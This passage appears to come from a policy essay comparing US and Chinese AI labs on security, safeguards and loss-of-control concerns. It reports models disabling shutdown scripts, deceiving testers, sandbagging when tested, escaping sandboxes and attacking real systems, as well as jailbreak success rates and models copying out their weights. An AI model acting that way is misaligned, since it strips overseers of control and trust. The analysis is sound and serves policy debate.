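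The Apollo author thinks that if AGI arrives soon, other Western groups and perhaps Chinese ones will very likely build it within a year of the first. The year's lead that security protects would then help only if somebody used it, for example if the US government took over the leading project and stopped the others. Chinese models are already close. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, though it had dropped to ninth by September as newer models came out. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

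Open weights weaken the case further. RAND points out that securing copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. An American lab likewise gains little safety by securing a model no more capable than Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Extreme security makes sense for models well ahead of the best open ones, especially those a lab uses internally before any release. Thiergart and colleagues have such models in mind, and their main case is a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. If automation greatly sped up the leader's progress, today's narrow gap might widen quickly, and a theft would then matter a great deal.

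Thiergart gives the risk of sabotage as another reason to invest in security even if China catches up. In a close race, each side has a motive to damage the other's models or training data, and nobody knows whether the victim could recover in time. The Apollo author considers sabotage much easier than theft once a lab is reasonably secure, because the lab can restrict the data leaving an isolated network but has to keep bringing new data in. An attacker might use that data to corrupt the system that monitors the main AI for misbehaviour. This could cause an accident that harms everyone, including the saboteur, so protection against it is valuable even to people who see no difference between American and Chinese labs.

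### Criminals and the model itself

Besides China, Aschenbrenner worries about terrorists and states such as North Korea, which could run a stolen model without its safeguards. The number of thieves matters as well as their character. In the model above, five independent thieves, each posing a 5% risk, would add 23 points instead of 6.65. The Apollo author argues that partial security is therefore worth having even if a top state can still break in, because that state would have its own reasons to keep the model away from terrorists.

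But this supports cheaper measures than the ones experts disagree about. By RAND's definitions, SL3 should stop criminals and terrorists, and SL4 should stop most operations by foreign intelligence agencies. The last and most expensive step, to SL5, protects against a handful of operations by the most capable governments. In this debate that mainly means China, so beliefs about China make the most difference at this step.

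The strongest reason for extreme measures that doesn't depend on rivals is that a model might try to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and say the defences against it largely overlap with those against states. Restricting the outgoing connection, for example, slows the transfer of weights whether a spy or the model starts it. Such defences lower h, the owner's own risk, so a lab would have reason to want them even without competitors. However, the first draft of the standard contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. Thiergart thinks nothing could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but she hopes to gain time. It is unclear whether the time gained would outweigh the damage to safety research, because nobody has measured either.

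### Ways around the vault

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights may still be able to steal the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 kinds of attack and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these insights. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that such insights needed protection more urgently than weights did, and that they could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power. He quotes an indictment alleging that a Google engineer got files out by pasting them into Apple's Notes app and saving them as PDFs. Someone who steals insights this way still needs chips to train a model, but securing the weights would not prevent the theft.

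A lab can distill a model without breaking in, by posing as an ordinary customer and training on the answers it gets. Anthropic publicly accused Chinese labs of doing this in February 2026, and its "2028" paper that May called it "systematic industrial espionage". On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had taken capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times. In September Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests on to Claude.

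Beijing rejected the agencies' claims as "unfounded accusations", said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute confirms that distillation is a standard technique. But she says the American charge is more specifically that Chinese companies used unauthorised access and other methods to extract restricted capabilities. She describes the allegations as still contested.

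Anthropic is an interested party, but its best evidence comes from China. It cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" that Chinese labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said labs use it to avoid building their own supply of training data. These statements make it likely that distillation is common, but they don't show how much of the Chinese labs' progress it explains.

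Anthropic complains that copies lack the original model's safeguards, which is partly right. A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy run by someone else. If the copying lab publishes its weights, users can also remove any safeguards it has added. But distillation doesn't by itself make a model unsafe, because the lab chooses which answers to train on, including refusals, and can add its own protections. The complaint about safeguards therefore assumes that the copying lab is careless, though even a careful lab would add to the number of organizations that have such a model.

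Even perfect security for a model's weights would not prevent distillation, because customers who buy access still receive the model's answers and can train another model on them. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a lab could keep running its models at all under SL5. A lab could protect its best models from distillation by keeping them in-house, but it would lose the revenue from selling access. To counter distillation, Anthropic prefers laws against it, more information sharing between labs and the government, and tighter chip controls, since distillation also takes computing power.

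## Do Chinese labs take fewer safety precautions than Western labs?

Much of the safer-hands argument rests on the belief that Chinese labs are careless. On the public evidence, they publish fewer safety tests than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their models are easier to misuse. But xAI, the maker of Grok, gets safety grades about as bad as theirs, and a good part of the measured difference comes from Chinese labs publishing their models' weights. Very little of the evidence concerns the risk of a lab losing control of a model.

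### What the labs publish

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, made the largest count of safety results published by Chinese AI companies. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to The Indian Express. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those 31 had one by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. SemiAnalysis counted results such as how often a model gave harmful answers or how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but not general claims that a company had tested its model.

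SemiAnalysis's counting method lowers the 3.6% figure. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers included 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products, and that they didn't count a main model's test results toward its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%. The count also starts before ChatGPT existed. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name versions and sizes differently. It also gave no comparable figures for American companies, which have published safety reports for some of their major launches. The 3.6% therefore can't show that Chinese labs disclose less than American ones.

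Its more damaging finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Counting each model size separately can't explain that. Similarly, in the older count that Anthropic cites, 3 of 13 Chinese labs had published safety results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

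A lab may still run safety tests without publishing the results. The system card for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, mentioned no safety tests before release, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders had no way to know whether the company had run any. DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own models) throughout development. Mint reports that DeepSeek also recommends limiting what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are allowed to do and requiring human approval for significant operations. Alibaba and Tencent describe safety measures of their own. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. These accounts come from the companies and contain few results that an outsider could check.

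Some testing happens outside the companies. CAICT, a research body affiliated with the Chinese government, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that China's official counterpart to the British and American AI institutes didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

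Chinese research on AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks it, lists a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The podcast's host estimates that English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. This growth makes it hard to argue that China lacks people who understand the problem, but it is weak evidence about the precautions Chinese labs take, since a lab can ignore papers by other researchers in the same country.

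### How easily the models help with harm

The best-known comparison of safeguards comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Anthropic reports that when CAISI tried a widely used jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 went along with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models tested alongside it went along with 8%. These figures cover only one technique and one Chinese model, from May 2025.

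Later tests of DeepSeek also found weak safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

Researchers from nine institutions assessed Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. The institutions included Brown University, Imperial College London and the Anthropic Fellows Program, so a competitor has some connection to the result. A machine-drafted summary, *Kimi K2.5*, reports that they found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but less likely to refuse dangerous requests. It also scored higher on misaligned behaviour, flattery and cooperation with misuse. One researcher then spent under $500 and about ten hours retraining the model, which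 cut its refusals from 100% to 5% while it kept its core abilities. Because the model had refused every request in that test before retraining, the experiment mainly shows what can happen after a lab publishes a model's weights and offers little evidence of how well Moonshot trained it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released the model in June 2026. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software, without openly malicious wording, it never refused across ten tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

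CAISI also tried to hijack Z.ai's model by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents it was processing. None of 31 public attacks worked. The model held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones, when CAISI's software kept adapting its attacks to the model. Z.ai had apparently done more about security than some of its Chinese competitors, so one poor result for DeepSeek doesn't represent all Chinese labs.

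SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a worse result for the same model than CAISI did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request sounded malicious, so the results may differ partly because SaferAI's tasks sounded more like ordinary technical work.

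Western models can also be jailbroken. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system its experts tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass, though the strength of protection varied by company. Attackers need more effort to bypass the best American labs' safeguards than those of Chinese labs.

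### What the Kimi K3 evaluation measured

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports findings on the model's capabilities and a separate finding on what it refuses to do.

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in capability. In a test using 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, compared with 76% for the American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, the American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target machine, on 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. In a second test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached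 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, few of those answers would have covered advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is a guess, but if it is right, Anthropic's safeguards limited Kimi K3 as well as Claude.

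The evaluators reported that Kimi K3's protections didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but they gave no comparable result for the American models. They had switched off those models' filters to measure their full abilities, so the tests couldn't show how often the models would refuse an ordinary customer. The 32% and 76% scores therefore measure ability rather than safety, and an American model without its filters would be more useful to a criminal than Kimi K3. However, the public versions of the American models have their filters on, while anyone can run Kimi K3 without any.

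### Open weights and closed services

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals but lacks the filters and monitoring of the company's own service, which complicates nearly every comparison above. In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI used the American models through their makers' online services, with the filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, and it warned that tests of the companies' own services might give different results. All the American models in its safeguards tests were closed, so differences in the results could reflect the method of release as well as the country. The set-up was still realistic for studying misuse by criminals, who can also download GLM-5.2.

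Comparing the companies' hosted services would be a fairer test, but there is little evidence of that kind. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the China Media Project, a research group, used a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's own website and easily obtained instructions for making explosives, drugs and poisons. DeepSeek claims to have a risk-control system there. The group lost its accounts on OpenAI's service when it tried one of the same prompts. This suggests that open weights don't explain the whole difference, but the tests were informal and the group gave no success rates. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Moonshot's hosted service with a copy run elsewhere without a filter. Only the hosted version reasoned before answering, so any difference could come from the filter or the reasoning.

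Whether to correct for open weights depends on what is being judged. If it is how dangerous a lab's conduct is today, publishing a model should count against the lab, because publication is a choice. But the safer-hands argument is about a future lab with a decisive lead, which would have good reason to keep its weights secret. Today's tests of downloaded Chinese models provide little evidence of how well such a lab would guard and supervise a secret model.

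Open release also has safety benefits that refusal tests don't measure. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code for Hugging Face. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which The Next Web identifies as GLM-5.2. The tests described above count a refusal as safe behaviour, but here refusals hindered a victim's defence. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, thinks advocates of open models overstate this benefit, because attackers adapt much faster than institutions such as hospitals.

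### Weak performers in the West

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies from America, China and Europe on the same scale. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks and was co-founded by Max Tegmark, the critic of the race quoted earlier. It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts awarded the grades. One of them, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute also explained Chinese regulation to the experts so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure.

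| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
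| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 points and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a difference of about one point. But Anthropic and xAI are two points apart. By these scores, which American lab leads matters more than whether the leading lab is American or Chinese, and policies such as export controls protect xAI's position as much as Anthropic's.

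The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The company has published a framework, but nothing in it connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Meta also has a framework, and a scheme that pays outsiders to report catastrophic risks, but the reviewers criticized it for enforcing an agreement that stops a former insider from disparaging the company. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no framework. The reviewers thought the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba in this area mostly reflected Chinese regulation. They called leaving the gravest risks to the government "complete passivity".

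The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than the American companies Meta and xAI in the "current harms" column, which includes results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use. The reviewers praised Alibaba for unexpectedly good benchmark results and for disclosing more than its peers about misaligned behaviour. The Chinese companies did much worse on risk assessment, where scores depend on tests that they have mostly not published.

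The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer its survey, so the panel had less information about them. The index also doesn't cover Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese challenge to the American labs that summer.

### Weaker models and interested testers

Chinese labs could argue that they have had less to test for, since a model that can't help anyone build a weapon needs fewer protections. Transformer criticized DeepSeek's silence but thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese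 AI goes rogue?*.

This excuse is becoming less convincing. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier. Waiting until the risks appear is also a poor plan for a lab that publishes weights, since it can't recall a model after discovering a risk.

Most of the testers have a stake in the answer. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. Anthropic competes with the labs it criticizes. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 evaluation makes that study less dependent on Washington, but Britain is an American ally. These interests can affect which models the testers choose, which attacks they try and which results they put first, but they don't make the numbers wrong.

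The best check on American findings about Chinese models is evidence from Chinese sources, who have an interest in making those models look safe. Lingua Sinica found in DeepSeek's own technical papers that its model's jailbreaking rate was up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. This supports the American finding about DeepSeek, but Alibaba, which is also Chinese, did better. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached conclusions similar to those of Western labs, according to the newsletter Import AI, so they evidently know how to run such tests and what to look for.

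### Evidence about control

There is much less to compare on whether labs can keep control of their models. The index's "existential safety" column comes closest to measuring this, since it covers each company's plans for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally and its research. Anthropic and OpenAI lead with a D+, while Meta gets the same F as every Chinese company. Supporters of the safer-hands argument can point to a real advantage for three American labs, but the same reviewers would say that even those three are badly prepared.

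In August 2026 an incident with Kimi K3 seemed to provide more direct evidence. The model escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and reached information outside it. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, says the test took place in the UK. The fuller Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) makes clear that Frontier Security, an American research firm, ran the test without AISI's involvement, using sandbox software that AISI gives away free. AISI said the problem came from the way Frontier had configured the software, and that the firm had offered no evidence for its claims.

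Unlike American models in several incidents that summer, the model didn't try to break into other organisations' systems. Moonshot neither ran the test nor set up the sandbox, so the episode is poor evidence about the company's precautions. If Frontier's account is right, a Chinese model can find and use a gap in its confinement, but there was little reason to think only American models could.

Models' ability to recognise tests can also distort comparisons between countries. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, ran models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through a test originally developed by Anthropic, which places a model in a fictional scenario where its goals or continued operation are under threat. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising such tests to doing so nearly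 as often as American ones. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised them almost 80% of the time. If models behave better when they recognise a test, older comparisons may have overstated the safety of American models, which began recognising tests earlier.

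## What have Chinese officials and scientists said about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials have named loss of control as a danger in every version of their main AI safety framework since 2024, and some of China's leading computer scientists warned about it earlier. The first version treated it as a future possibility. The third, from September 2026, describes models that have already refused to shut down and broken into outside systems. These warnings weaken the assumption that only Western developers take the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence of how Chinese labs behave, because the frameworks are recommendations and a compulsory safety standard for AI agents was still being drafted in September 2026.

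### Two ambiguous words

Chinese statements about AI safety are easy to misread in translation. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so it can refer to an AI catastrophe, but also to hacking or politically sensitive content. He notes that Party leaders had said for years that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The context suggested that they mostly meant national security and the state's own control over the technology.

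"Loss of control" is also vague. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found no definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes two senses. In the first, a system stops working as its rules or users intend, and in the second, people can no longer manage it. A chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party would be out of control only in the first sense, since its operator could switch it off. AI safety researchers worry about systems that are out of control in both senses.

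### Warnings from scientists

In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI lab, co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI. According to Sheehan, Gao and his co-authors described a system that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and said the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures. Gao advises the government, and as of 2024 he was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. The paper came out before ChatGPT and before governments began holding summits on AI safety, so it is hard to dismiss as diplomacy.

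Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities. He began to mention AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. In May 2024 Yao and two other Tsinghua professors, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

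Yao and Zhang have also signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI development. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

These are mostly academics, whom a lab can ignore, so a warning from DeepSeek is more relevant to how frontier models get built. The Korea Times reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent company paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". That word could also describe an agent that deletes the wrong files, so it doesn't show that Liang fears an AI system nobody can stop. DeepSeek also hasn't published safety tests, and the warning doesn't make up for that.

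Outsiders may also miss Chinese work on the danger Gao described. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress on AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

### Three versions of the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers these risks more extensively than any other official text. TC260, a national standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI.

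TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) puts uncontrollable AI last in its long list of risks, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The official English translation describes a risk of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". The original wording may be more tentative, because a Reuters report carried by NDTV translates it to mean that such a future "could not be ruled out".

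The proposed response was thin. The table of risks and countermeasures at the end of the document lists only one technical measure for uncontrollable AI, which is to have effective emergency controls for AI used in government, critical infrastructure and other areas affecting public safety. That might not cover a model running inside its developer's own data centre. The committee also proposed registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity and requiring safety protection throughout their life, but it didn't say what the threshold should be.

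Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It warned that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then seek resources and power, and it made preventing loss of control a governance principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe a new appendix that begins with human control. The appendix says people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The CAC later published an expert commentary on its website that said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

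The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. The 2024 version promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the 2026 version adds threats to human survival and development.

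The biggest change is that the framework now lists behaviour that departs from what developers expect among the inherent flaws of models, beside hallucination. It still lists escape from human control among the wider social effects of AI. A model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports that some models changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The box names no company, but the last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier.

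| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How it describes the danger** | AI may one day seek power and compete with humans for control | This may follow a sudden leap in intelligence | AI is already improving itself, and some models have resisted shutdown or deceived testers |
| **Where it appears** | Last of the ethical risks | Also a principle of governance | Also in the preface and among the inherent flaws of models |
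| **Main response** | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human final decisions, circuit breakers | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with an appendix on agents |

TC260 has always put innovation first, and its 2026 text still calls innovation the top priority. The 2024 and 2026 texts also list foreign export restrictions, which an American official would call a safety measure, as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

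TC260 has used similar language elsewhere. One of nine ethical principles from the committee is "Control Remains with Humans", according to *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

### What the leaders have said

In January 2025, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't step on the accelerator with confidence. With this comparison, he presented safety as a condition for developing AI quickly rather than a reason to slow down.

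Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The Korea Times reports that he has since repeated the point to Donald Trump. Sheehan found nearly the same words in a set of ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021. He was cautious about the norms because they were non-binding and came from only one ministry.

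The Foreign Ministry responded to American warnings that September, after Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development worldwide with China's cooperation. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. State newspapers accused the American companies of trying to preserve their dominance.

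A day later Guo sounded less dismissive. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and he wanted the United Nations to play the main role. Across his answers, Guo accepted that AI could escape control but rejected the idea that American companies should decide how fast others develop it. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia similarly said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

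That same Monday, Trump compared the concern about AI to a "global warming scam" and said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. So in public, at least, Beijing was treating loss of control more seriously than the White House. Supporters of the safer-hands argument can reply that public statements are easy to make and that the labs matter more, but the same reply applies to American companies' statements about safety.

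Other Chinese officials are mainly worried about who controls AI. On September 13, according to NDTV, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. His warning is close to the safer-hands argument in reverse, with the Americans as the dangerous owners.

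### Is the concern sincere?

In 2024 Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" of real concern, which had begun among elite scientists and seemed to be reaching the leadership. In July 2024 a major Party document called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", though *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", can also mean "security", which leaves some doubt about what the Party meant. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. His organisation works on AI safety in China and has an interest in cooperation, but it follows the Chinese debate more closely than most.

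The Party also has a selfish reason to worry about losing control of AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. So a government set on misusing AI could still want to be good at alignment, and its plans for misuse may even make it want this more.

Sceptics can point to the frameworks' diplomatic purpose. TC260 presented the first one as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which is addressed to other governments. An expert quoted in China Daily, a state newspaper, said measures like these showed China's "openness and willingness to cooperate". In the Korea Times column, Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg took the English text of version 3.0 as a sign that Beijing was aiming at Western readers.

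The English text is weak evidence for this, because both earlier versions also had official translations. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. The CAC released that version during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than waiting for the UN General Assembly a week later. The first version had also already led to Chinese technical standards. Version 3.0 came out during cybersecurity week too, and Xinhua, the state news agency, reports that companies and research institutes helped write it. Its appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages in Chinese, which seems like a lot of work for a gesture to foreigners. The whole document runs to about 130 pages in the two languages, so it can't have been a hasty answer to Amodei's proposal, which came out only two days earlier.

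A more serious objection is that "control" may mostly mean political control. Sheehan and Singer say that politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. But TC260 now also warns about models that deceive their testers or disable shutdown scripts, which a government concerned only with content would have little need to do. The government now seems to worry about losing control of AI as well as about censorship.

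None of this shows how much the government would give up for safety. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Beijing has since pushed companies to use AI in every industry, hoping it will drive economic growth.

### The view that AI is manageable

CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, and expect technical standards, regulation and state oversight to contain its risks. They could sincerely hold this view and still reject a pause. Tse's remark about priorities is consistent with this, since two governments could agree on the dangers but disagree about which ones require slowing down.

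The view barely accounts for a system that resists its operators. A circuit breaker works only if the AI can't get around it. In 2025 TC260 recommended one-click controls for emergencies, and a year later it described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts. Such controls may still be useful, but a government that relies on them needs to know how often they fail.

Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" is harder to reconcile with caution. Xu acknowledged the need for balance, and he may have meant only that people don't take a danger seriously until they encounter it. But a plan to speed up for this reason would lead labs towards more dangerous models before they had learned to control them. American companies have made a similar argument for working at the frontier, because they can study the newest models there.

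### From words to practice

Binding rules would be the clearest evidence that the concern affects what labs do, but the frameworks are not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary guidance of America's standards agency, though they think China is likely to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention cover labels on AI-generated content, not loss of control.

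China also has a national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists it as GB/T 45654—2025, and the "T" means it is recommended rather than compulsory.

Version 2.0 also introduced a way of grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help turn this into a formal standard. Because intelligence is one of the factors, such a standard could eventually support stricter rules for more capable models. So far, the grading scheme only gives sector regulators a basis on which they might write such rules.

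The government has moved faster on agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to get better at discovering, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should be told about an agent's decisions and keep the final say. The policy addresses the right problem, but an instruction to improve is hard to enforce. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

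The compulsory standard for agents could have more force. Tse says it would be the first of its kind in the world. Whether it makes labs safer will depend on details such as whether an agent must pass a shutdown test before release, who runs the test, and whether the standard covers agents that a lab uses only internally. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that China was also accelerating research into a broader AI law, though such research commits the government to very little.

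Spending, especially on testing, would also be evidence of sincere concern. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. A state laboratory with enough chips and staff to test the strongest Chinese models before release would be hard to explain as mere diplomacy. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but Beijing hasn't proposed, as Anthropic has, placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

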